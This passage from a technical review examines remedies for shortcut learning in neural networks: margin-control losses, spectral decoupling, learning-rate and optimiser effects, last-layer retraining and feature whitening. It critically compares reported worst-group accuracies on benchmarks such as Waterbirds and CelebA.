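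Defenders reply that labelling a small validation set is affordable, and much cheaper than labelling all the training data. This is reasonable when the minority is fairly common, but blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training set, so finding 100 of them in a random sample would mean labelling nearly 12,000 pictures. A deliberate search would cost less, but the developer has to know what to search for.

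A third possibility is to infer the validation groups as well. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) uses a trained model's behaviour to divide the validation set into parts with different mixtures of groups, then selects the settings with the highest accuracy on the worst part. The paper reports that this works without precise group labels. The inferred parts must still differ in the shortcut that matters, and Delzer and Bender's failures with clustering suggest that this is hard to achieve when the minority is tiny.

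The affordability argument also assumes that someone has already identified the shortcut. In MIMIC-CXR, a chest X-ray dataset, hospital tags, strips and medical devices could all correlate with the diagnosis, but none of them has group labels.

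## Changing the loss or the optimiser

Changing the loss or the optimiser leaves the data as they are, whereas rebalancing changes how much each training example counts and so requires knowing or guessing the example's group. One approach is to use a loss that favours equal margins. A perfect core feature can give every training example the same margin, but a shortcut gives the majority larger margins than the minority, so such a loss could discourage the shortcut without group labels.

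### Equal margins in the linear task

In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, each example has a shortcut coordinate of size B, a core coordinate equal to the label, and d − 2 noise coordinates. Without the noise, the margins are

majority: w_core + B·w_shortcut,

minority: w_core − B·w_shortcut.

The margins are equal only if w_shortcut is zero. The max-margin classifier's margins only have to be at least 1, so they can differ, and Theorem 1 showed that this can favour the shortcut.

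Theorem 2 covers the case with noise. Suppose there are fewer dimensions than training examples (d < n) and a linear classifier gives every training example the same positive margin b. Then, with probability 1, the classifier puts weight b on the core feature and zero on everything else.

Requiring equal margins gives n equations in d unknowns, and a weight of b on the core feature solves all of them. This solution is unique because the noise is random and the shortcut is right on some examples and wrong on others, so no coordinate is a combination of the others across the training set.

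With more dimensions than examples, there are infinitely many solutions, because the noise can compensate for any difference between the groups. One is the classifier from the worked example in the section on scale, where the shortcut contributed about nine times as much as the core feature.

Puli and colleagues acknowledge that an overparameterised model can have more than one equal-margin solution, and suggest choosing among them with a penalty on the weights, but this may not be enough. When the worked example allowed noise weights on all 100 examples, the max-margin classifier gave every example the same margin, so it was also the equal-margin classifier with the smallest norm. The shortcut still contributed 0.70 and the core feature 0.09. Theorem 2 therefore cannot explain why equal margins would help a network that can memorise its training set.

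### Four losses with a finite target

The logistic loss, ℓ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)), keeps decreasing as the margin m grows. Puli and colleagues propose four "margin control" losses that start to increase once the margin passes some value. In the table, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and T, u and λ are constants chosen by the developer.

| Loss | Formula | Example setting | Margin with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
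| Damped | ℓ(m·(1 − σ(m/T))) | T = 1 | 1.28 |
| Stitched | ℓ(m) if m ≤ u, ℓ(2u − m) if m > u | u = 1 | 1.00 |
| Log penalty | ℓ(m) + λ·log(1 + m²) | λ = 0.1 | 2.65 |
| Spectral decoupling | ℓ(m) + λ·m² | λ = 0.1 | 1.18 |

The stitched loss reflects the logistic curve at a margin of u, so with u = 1 a margin of 3 has the same loss as a margin of −1. The two penalties work because the slope of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the margin m grows, so the slope of either penalty eventually exceeds it. The penalty's slope is 2λm for spectral decoupling and about 2λ/m for the log penalty.

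The damped loss multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows. With x = m/T, the input to the logistic loss is T·x·(1 − σ(x)). Setting its derivative to zero gives

x·σ(x) = 1, or x = 1 + exp(−x),

which has the solution x ≈ 1.278. At that point x·(1 − σ(x)) equals x − 1, so the largest possible input is 0.278T. Puli and colleagues describe 0.278T as the margin at the optimum, but it is the damped value. The model's actual margin there is 1.278T.

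On the four-point dataset from the section on group imbalance, with B = 1 and p = 0.9, standard training left a weight of 1.10 on the shortcut while the core weight grew without bound. With spectral decoupling at λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when both groups have a finite margin of 1.18, so training ends with a core weight of 1.18 and a shortcut weight of zero.

In the linear task with 1,000 examples and d = 300, the new losses brought test accuracy to 100% or close to it within 5,000 epochs, while standard training was still below 50% after 100,000. Part of the advantage is probably speed, since a loss with a finite minimum avoids the logarithmic convergence that kept standard training far from its limit. The new losses also converge to a better classifier. By the earlier idealised estimate, the max-margin classifier that standard training approaches would get only about 62% of new minority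 examples right.

### Two explanations of spectral decoupling

*Gradient Starvation* introduced spectral decoupling for a different reason, to stop a strong feature from holding back weaker ones. In its theory of very wide networks, αᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(mᵢ)) measures how strongly example i still pulls on the weights. With an ordinary penalty on the weights, training ends when

mᵢ = (1/λ)·Σⱼ (U S² Uᵀ)ᵢⱼ αⱼ.

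Every example's margin depends on the α's of the others, through the feature strengths in S. The paper replaces the penalty on the weights with one on the outputs, (λ/2)·Σᵢ ŷᵢ². The matrices then cancel, leaving

mᵢ = αᵢ/λ.

Each example's equation now contains only its own α, so a strong feature in one example no longer affects the pull of another. Because the equation is also the same for every example, they all end with the same margin. The original derivation therefore gives the property that Puli and colleagues use to explain the method.

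The two arguments apply to different models. The matrices cancel only if the model can set each training output independently, which a linear model with 300 dimensions and 1,000 examples cannot do. Theorem 2 covers that linear model, but not the overparameterised models in which the matrices cancel. In these overparameterised models, equal margins do not determine which features the model uses, so success depends on the path of training or on other regularisation.

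### Results with and without group labels

Puli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and a BERT model on CivilComments. They compared the four losses with standard training, Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast. Correct-n-Contrast also infers groups from a first model, then trains a second to represent examples with the same label similarly, whatever their inferred group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The first figure in each cell uses settings chosen with validation group labels, and the second uses settings chosen by accuracy averaged over the classes, which needs no group labels.

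| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.8 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 57.5 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7 / 71.7 | 75.2 / 53.3 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 68.0 / 60.0 | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Damped | 78.6 / 74.8 | 79.4 / 70.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Stitched | 75.9 / 74.5 | 81.1 / 76.7 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Log penalty | 78.2 / 77.9 | 82.8 / 74.2 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
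| Spectral decoupling | 80.5 / 78.7 | 81.4 / 70.3 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

With group labels, the new losses do about as well as the two-stage methods on CivilComments and better on Waterbirds. Without group labels, each new loss beats every other method on all three datasets. The new losses are also faster, taking about 20 minutes per epoch on CelebA, compared with 80 for Just Train Twice and 180 for Correct-n-Contrast.

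These averages come from only two seeds. For standard training on CelebA with group labels, the reported standard deviation is 9.4 points, so the two runs were at least 13 points apart, which is more than the gap between standard training and the best new loss in that column. The differences on Waterbirds, and on CelebA without group labels, are large compared with the reported variation.

Tuning was also unequal. On the image datasets, the search for standard training covered eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The search for spectral decoupling covered 96 settings, combining each of those eight with 12 pairs of targets. The targets differed between the classes because more than three-quarters of the examples in each dataset belong to one class, and a shared limit on the margins might have made the network predict that class for every example. Some of the gain may therefore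 come from treating the rarer class differently, which standard training did not do here. The damped loss had only 24 settings and still beat standard training throughout, so the larger search cannot fully explain the gain.

The choice of baseline matters even more in the original paper. *Gradient Starvation* reports that, over ten runs, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy by three points. Puli and colleagues reached a similar worst-group accuracy of 81.4%, but their tuned baseline was 72.8%, so their gain was about 9 points rather than 43.

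### Learning rate and weight decay

Puli and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy under standard training on CelebA varied by more than 20 points across eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and exceeded 60% with only two of them. With each margin-control loss, accuracy on the worst group exceeded 70% for all eight, although they tuned the loss's own settings separately for each combination.

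They suggest that a large learning rate and strong weight decay make training too unstable for margins to keep growing, which has much the same effect as a margin-control loss. Their best standard model came from epoch 13 of a run with the larger learning rate, and its loss was about 0.4 on both the majority and the minority. In a run with a smaller learning rate, the minority had clearly higher losses. The comparison is weak evidence about the cause, because any model that does well on the minority will tend to have similar losses on the two groups.

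Weight decay alone is an unlikely explanation. In the linear task, a stronger penalty on the weights lowered test accuracy, because a model needs smaller weights to use a shortcut with B = 10 than to use the core feature.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, tested the learning rate more systematically. In most experiments they kept the rate constant within each run, used no weight penalty and trained until the network had fitted every training example. Across runs they raised the rate until training diverged or accuracy collapsed, usually with at least three seeds per setting. The test sets had no correlation between shortcut and label, except on CelebA, where they measured worst-group accuracy.

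| Data | Minority share in training | Network | Lowest and highest accuracy across learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 2.5% | fully connected | 72.7% / 76.1% |
| Coloured digits | 2.5% | ResNet-18 | 68.3% / 91.5% |
| Two digits, the brighter one a shortcut | 2.5% | ResNet-50 | 42.0% / 95.7% |
| Digit (shortcut) beside a photograph | 10% | ResNet-18 | 26.2% / 47.5% |
| CelebA | not given | Swin transformer, pretrained | 40.9% / 48.2% |

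Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate. The effect was small for the pretrained transformer, and that result may not be comparable with others on CelebA because the paper describes gender as the core feature and hair colour as the shortcut. Other settings also helped. For a ResNet-18 on coloured digits, tuning the learning rate gave up to 92.2% accuracy, and tuning only the batch size, the momentum or a penalty on squared weights gave about 90%. Combining a high learning rate with this penalty gave 94.3%.

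Barsbey and colleagues propose that large steps make a network's outputs grow quickly while it still relies on the shortcut. The network then makes confident mistakes on the minority, and these dominate the loss. Suppose 2.5% of the examples are in the minority and the network uses only the shortcut. With margins of 2 on the majority and −2 on the minority, the minority accounts for 30% of the loss. With margins of 8 and −8, it accounts for 99.8%. The effect resembles giving the minority a larger weight, but it doesn't require group labels.

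Small steps would not produce such margins. According to the analysis of early learning, with small steps the shortcut's contribution settles at log(p/(1 − p)), or 3.7 in this example, where the gradients from the two groups cancel. A large step can overshoot that point, and the minority's gradient then reduces the shortcut's weight. In the experiments, networks in which the minority's share of the loss had peaked higher also had better test accuracy. But the theory only describes what happens to the loss as outputs grow, so it does not prove that the minority's gradient will strengthen the core feature rather than lead the network to memorise the exceptions.

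The study also found evidence against the equal-margin explanation. On both the coloured digits and the paired digits, the average losses of the two groups were closer at the low learning rate, although the high one gave better accuracy. The difference was tiny on the coloured digits (a ratio of 0.0039 against 0.0034). Barsbey's networks had fitted all their training data, whereas the best CelebA model of Puli and colleagues still had a substantial training loss, so the two studies may involve different mechanisms.

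### Noisy labels and imperfect core features

A perfect core feature cannot give equal margins if some labels are wrong. To check CelebA for this problem, Puli and colleagues trained with the damped loss on a subset with equal group sizes, which removed the correlation between hair colour and gender. Worst-group accuracy was 89%, and many of the misclassified pictures showed people who looked blond but were labelled "non-blond". A network can push such a picture to the target margin only by memorising it. On the full dataset, the new losses still improved on standard training, so they can tolerate some label noise.

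Some labels are ambiguous rather than wrong, as with certain comments in CivilComments. If the shortcut adds no information once the core feature is known, the best predictor still ignores it, but the predictor's margins will vary from example to example. Puli and colleagues leave this case to future work.

The harder case is a shortcut that predicts the training labels better than the core feature does. *Gradient Starvation* tested spectral decoupling on coloured digits with 25% of the labels flipped, so the digit matched the label 75% of the time. The colour matched it 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test data. Standard training reached 23.7% test accuracy and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained without colour.

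The network trained with spectral decoupling still used the colour. On blank coloured images, both networks followed the colour and were right only 9.4% of the time. The one trained with spectral decoupling was less confident, however, so the digit could override the colour when both were present. The loss alone does not explain this balance, because in a model that simply adds the two cues, the more predictive colour would get the larger weight at any penalty strength. The researchers also tuned the method on the test environment, as is usual for this benchmark, so they used the reversed correlation to choose how much the penalty should restrain the network.

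### Shortcuts that are never wrong

Theorem 2 requires at least one training example that contradicts the shortcut. If all examples lie at (1, 10) or (−1, −10), every linear classifier gives them equal margins. Gradient descent from zero on any loss that depends only on the margin then moves the weights along (1, 10), and the shortcut contributes 99% of the output.

Switching to Adam can alter this result, because its first step depends almost entirely on the sign of each gradient and so changes both weights by the same amount. The shortcut then supplies 10/11 (91%) of the output. This is still far too much, but in a nonlinear network, changing the weights at a more even pace can give the core feature time to develop.

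Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes plain gradient steps on small batches. They trained a two-layer network to tell the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2, with a small red patch on every 0 and a green one on every 1 and 2. When they swapped the colours at test time, the network trained with Adam was 86% accurate and the one trained with SGD was 66.6% accurate. Adam also gave better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA.

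Muon, a newer optimiser, evens out learning more directly by setting all the nonzero singular values of each layer's update matrix to approximately 1, so that no direction dominates. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) shows that an idealised version of Muon learns all the principal components of imbalanced data at the same rate, although Adam did about as well in the experiments.

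Learning features at an equal pace is not always an advantage. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one pixel to each handwritten digit, in a position that always revealed the class, then tested the networks on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon, but as they made it brighter, Muon overtook SGD. They attribute this to SGD learning the strongest feature first, which helps when the digit is stronger than the pixel and hurts when it is weaker, while Muon learns both together. A developer would need images without the pixel to choose between the optimisers and to stop training at the peak.

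Even when an optimiser helps a network learn the core feature, the final predictions may hardly use it. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks on Shah and colleagues' images of a digit stacked on a car or truck, with the digit matching the label 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 14.2% with Adam and 0.8% with SGD. Refitting only the last layer on data with balanced groups raised it to 84.7% and 71.0%.

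## Reusing or rescaling learned features

Refitting the last layer could fix Vasudeva's networks only because their earlier layers already encoded information about the car or truck. The last layer of a network is a linear classifier, and the layers below it compute its inputs, the learned features. A network can fail on minority examples because the lower layers never learned the core feature, or because the last layer gives that feature too little weight. Refitting the last layer or rescaling the features may be enough to fix the second problem, but the first requires training the lower layers differently.

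### Refitting the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* assumes that the core feature is present but underweighted. Its method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has four steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way on all the training data.
2. Remove the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Draw a small held-out set with the same number of examples from every group, and compute the network's features for each one.
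4. Fit a new last layer to these features by logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that sets many of them to zero.

The researchers repeat the last two steps with ten random balanced sets and average the resulting weights. Each set has only 532 pictures for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA. Balancing removes the shortcut's correlation with the label, as in subsampling, but the lower layers keep what they learned from the full training set. The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy:

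| Dataset | Standard training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 92.9% / 94.2% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 74.7% / 82.1% | 77.7% / 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% | 69.9% / 88.9% |

DFR roughly matches group DRO without group labels for the training set, but it needs them for the held-out set. It also fits weights to the held-out examples, which group DRO uses only for tuning. The gain on CelebA would be smaller against the better-tuned baseline in Idrissi's comparison.

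### What ordinary networks have learned

The same paper tested whether networks that rely on the background can still recognise the bird. One network trained on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had its matching background, so k was zero. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. The first network could evidently recognise the birds, but misleading backgrounds often led it to classify them wrongly.

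That ability may have come from pretraining. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) refitted only the last layer of a ResNet-50 that had been trained on ImageNet but not on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the whole network had first been trained on Waterbirds. A ResNet-50 that started from random weights was not competitive. Success on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a network can learn a core feature from data that contain a shortcut.

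Networks without pretraining provide better evidence. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* used pictures with a 0 or 1 in the top half as the shortcut and a more complex core feature in the bottom half. When the top digit always matched the label, a ResNet-20 had a worst-group accuracy of zero. Refitting its last layer on balanced data still recovered the core feature with high accuracy if the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. When the top digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of the training pictures, refitting worked almost as well as training on the bottom half alone, even for cars and trucks.

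In these experiments, the core feature was missing only when the shortcut was both much simpler and never wrong. This broadly agrees with the XOR analysis described earlier, in which a near-perfect shortcut suppresses the core feature but a weaker one may only delay it. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that there is still no general theoretical justification for DFR's assumption that a network learns both features.

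Many remedies that train the whole network seem to help mainly by changing the last layer. In the experiments of Izmailov and colleagues, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO. After the last layer was refitted, standard training reached 91.1% and group DRO 90%. No method designed to protect small groups kept a lead of more than one or two points after refitting on any of their six datasets. Weight decay followed a similar pattern on CelebA, where training without it gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest afterwards. A better pretrained network made more difference. With a large ConvNeXt, standard training followed by refitting reached 97.2% on Waterbirds.

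Refitting the last layer is sometimes less effective. When the last layer of an ImageNet network was refitted on the repainted pictures from the texture experiments, the network classified by shape rather than texture 34.0% of the time, up from 21.4%. Training the whole network on those pictures raised the figure to 81%. On a chest X-ray dataset, where most pictures of collapsed lungs also show a chest drain, refitting often didn't improve results. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the last layer already weighted the features correctly, but the same result would occur if the network had never learned the signs of a collapsed lung.

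### Refitting with fewer labels

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested how much of the benefit survives without group labels in the held-out set. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Data for refitting the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole network trained with balanced classes) | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
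| Held-out set, unbalanced | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Held-out set, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Selected disagreements | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Held-out set, groups balanced (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

The Waterbirds column overstates how well the methods without group labels work, because the held-out pictures of each kind of bird are split evenly between land and water backgrounds.

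The fourth row is selective last-layer finetuning (SELF). It compares the predictions of the finished network with those of a copy saved earlier in training, and selects the held-out examples on which they differ most. Only those examples need class labels, and they make up less than 3% of the held-out set and can be as few as 20. SELF then adjusts the existing last layer on them instead of fitting a new one.

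The worst group is overrepresented among the selected examples. Disagreement between the early and finished networks can find these examples whichever network relies more on the shortcut. This helps on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy falls during training, so the early network's mistakes don't identify minority examples well. The researchers still used some group labels to choose the settings, although they report that 1% of those labels was enough.

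LaBonte and colleagues got a more surprising result without group labels. They held back 5% of the data, trained the network on the rest and refitted the last layer on the held-back part, balancing the classes in both steps. On three of the four datasets, this beat training the whole network on all the data, by up to 17 percentage points, even though both parts had the same group imbalance. They called this a "free lunch" and left its cause as an open question.

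In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that the max-margin classifier explained why last-layer retraining works. They thought training might squeeze a class's features together around the majority's average, while the held-out features stayed spread out and let gradient descent find a better separator. Their measurements did not support this. The training features had not collapsed after more than three times the usual number of steps, and the refitted layer was still far from the max-margin classifier after ten times the usual number.

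They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for training and refitting. Refitting helped substantially only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it hurt when the balance was worse. Hill and colleagues trace much of the earlier gain on CelebA and CivilComments to a weak baseline. The 2023 experiments balanced classes by drawing rare ones more often, which works badly on these datasets when training the whole network but does little harm when training only the last layer. The main benefit therefore comes from better-balanced refitting data, and refitting is unlikely to help much without it.

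### Whitening the features

Whitening also reuses existing features, but rescales them before the last layer is fitted. It centres the features, finds their principal directions and divides the values along each direction by their standard deviation. Every direction then has a variance of 1, and no two are correlated. Holstege and colleagues propose whitening for linear probes, which are linear classifiers fitted to a network's frozen features. Whitening requires no group labels.

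For example, in the two-input ridge regression from the section on regularisation, with B = 10, dividing the shortcut by 10 standardises the inputs, so both have the same variance. But they are still correlated, so their sum varies much more than their difference.

Whitening takes the sum and the difference, each divided by √2, and divides them by their standard deviations, 1.38 and 0.32. Majority examples end up at a distance of 1.03 from the origin and minority examples at 4.47, so the direction that distinguishes the core feature from the shortcut is no longer a small one. With a penalty of τ = 1, the contributions to the output are:

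| Preparation of the data | Core feature | Shortcut | Output on a minority example of class +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.74 | −0.58 |
| Standardisation | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Whitening | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

After whitening, the penalty shrinks every direction by the same factor, 1/(1 + τ), so it no longer moves weight from the core feature to the shortcut.

In whitened coordinates, the squared length of the weight vector is proportional to the sum of the squared margins on the training data:

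‖v‖² = (1/(n − 1))·Σ mᵢ².

After whitening, penalising the weights of a linear model on centred data is the same as penalising large outputs. Holstege and colleagues show that, in this setting, whitening with an ordinary weight penalty is equivalent to spectral decoupling with a target of zero. Whitening also favours equal margins, and in Puli's linear task with fewer dimensions than examples, the whitened max-margin classifier uses only the core feature.

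When there are more dimensions than examples, whitening loses much of this advantage. The max-margin classifier on whitened data is then the classifier with the smallest norm in the original coordinates that gives every training example a margin of exactly 1. In the worked example from the section on scale, the ordinary max-margin classifier already had this property, so whitening would leave it essentially unchanged, and it would still rely mainly on the shortcut.

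Holstege and colleagues prove a more favourable result for this regime. With p = 0.9 and feature noise of standard deviation 0.1, the core weight approaches 0.97 and the shortcut's contribution approaches 0.02, whatever the shortcut's scale. However, the theorem assumes that the number of examples grows while the length of each noise vector stays fixed. Memorising the growing minority then requires such a large weight norm that even an ordinary max-margin classifier would favour the core feature. In their simulation with 1,000 examples, whitening still clearly beat standard training when there were more noise dimensions than examples.

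On real data, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a linear probe on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Standardisation lowered accuracy on Waterbirds by about 10 points, so equalising the scale of individual features can reduce accuracy if their correlations remain. Adding whitening to DFR improved results on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets.

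Whitening relies on the shortcut lying in the directions with the most variance. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words in MultiNLI may not be a simple, high-variance feature, and may even be needed to judge some sentence pairs. If the core feature has more variance than the shortcut, whitening removes that advantage.

Rescaling also fails when the number of noise dimensions is close to the number of examples. Some directions then have almost no variance in the sample by chance, and dividing by their tiny standard deviations inflates them until the classifier can use them to memorise the training examples. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting the estimated variances before dividing. The adjustment mattered in the simulation, but its effect on the three benchmarks was not statistically significant.

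### Making a network learn additional features

When the core feature is missing, refitting and whitening have nothing to recover. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tries to make new networks learn what earlier ones ignored. The testbed is Shah's set of stacked pictures, in which a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a truck. The method trains a series of networks on the same pictures:

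1. Train a network until it converges.
2. Decompose each weight matrix by singular value decomposition and store the three input directions with the largest singular values. These are the directions to which the layer responds most strongly.
3. Start again with new random weights. At every step, remove the part of the gradient and of the weights that lies along the stored directions.
4. Add the new network's three strongest directions to the store and repeat.

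If the columns of V are the stored directions for a layer, the gradient G becomes G(I − VVᵀ). The new network cannot use those directions in that layer, so it has to fit the labels in another way.

To measure which features four-layer, fully connected networks used, Yunis replaced one half of each test picture with its counterpart from the other class and kept the label. In the early rounds, swapping the digit raised the error rate to almost 100%, while swapping the photograph changed nothing. In later rounds, swapping the photograph produced an error rate of more than 60%, so the networks had come to rely on the photographed car or truck. Flattening each weight matrix into one vector and removing stored directions from it did not work, and neither did switching to the Muon optimiser.

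The later networks made more errors on ordinary test pictures as they lost access to the digit. Images of their first-layer weights suggest that they began using the photograph only after exhausting finer and finer details of the digit. A linear probe on the middle layers of five networks identified the vehicle 65.1% of the time in early rounds and 69.3% in late rounds (standard deviation 3.9 points), a modest gain in the information available for reuse.

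The method did not extend to larger image networks. Yunis trained ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet images, combined their features and fitted a linear probe to classify images from a different dataset, CIFAR-100. Ten networks from the projection method reached 30.4% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for ten trained independently. This is probably because a network can relearn the same feature with its inputs rearranged, which satisfies the ban on old directions without adding information.

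Yunis therefore replaced the ban with a penalty on similarity between networks, measured by which pictures each network represents as alike. Rearranging the features does not change this measure. Accuracy rose to 35.7%, but a comparable penalty did not improve language modelling. These larger experiments measured transfer to new data and had no known shortcut, so they do not show that either method improves worst-group accuracy.

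### When the data cannot decide

Even if a network has learned both features, something must determine which one it uses. In the stacked pictures, a developer who wants to recognise digits and one who wants to recognise vehicles have the same training data and labels. Any method that uses only those data must give both developers the same classifier, so it will give the wrong answer for at least one of them when a 0 appears with a truck.

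Whitening cannot avoid this. If the shortcut is never wrong, as in the first example in the section on scale, the two features vary along a single direction. Whitening rescales that direction without changing the balance between the features. Training diverse networks can produce one candidate that uses the digit and another that uses the vehicle, but someone still has to choose between them or decide how to combine them.

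DFR recovered the core feature from some networks whose training data never contradicted the shortcut. This was possible only because DFR retrained the last layer on a balanced held-out set that did contradict it. Even one correctly labelled picture of a 0 with a truck is enough outside information to choose between a classifier that uses only the digit and one that uses only the vehicle. A preference for shape over texture, or for low-variance features over high-variance ones, can also settle the choice, but it is an assumption about the task that the training data cannot confirm.
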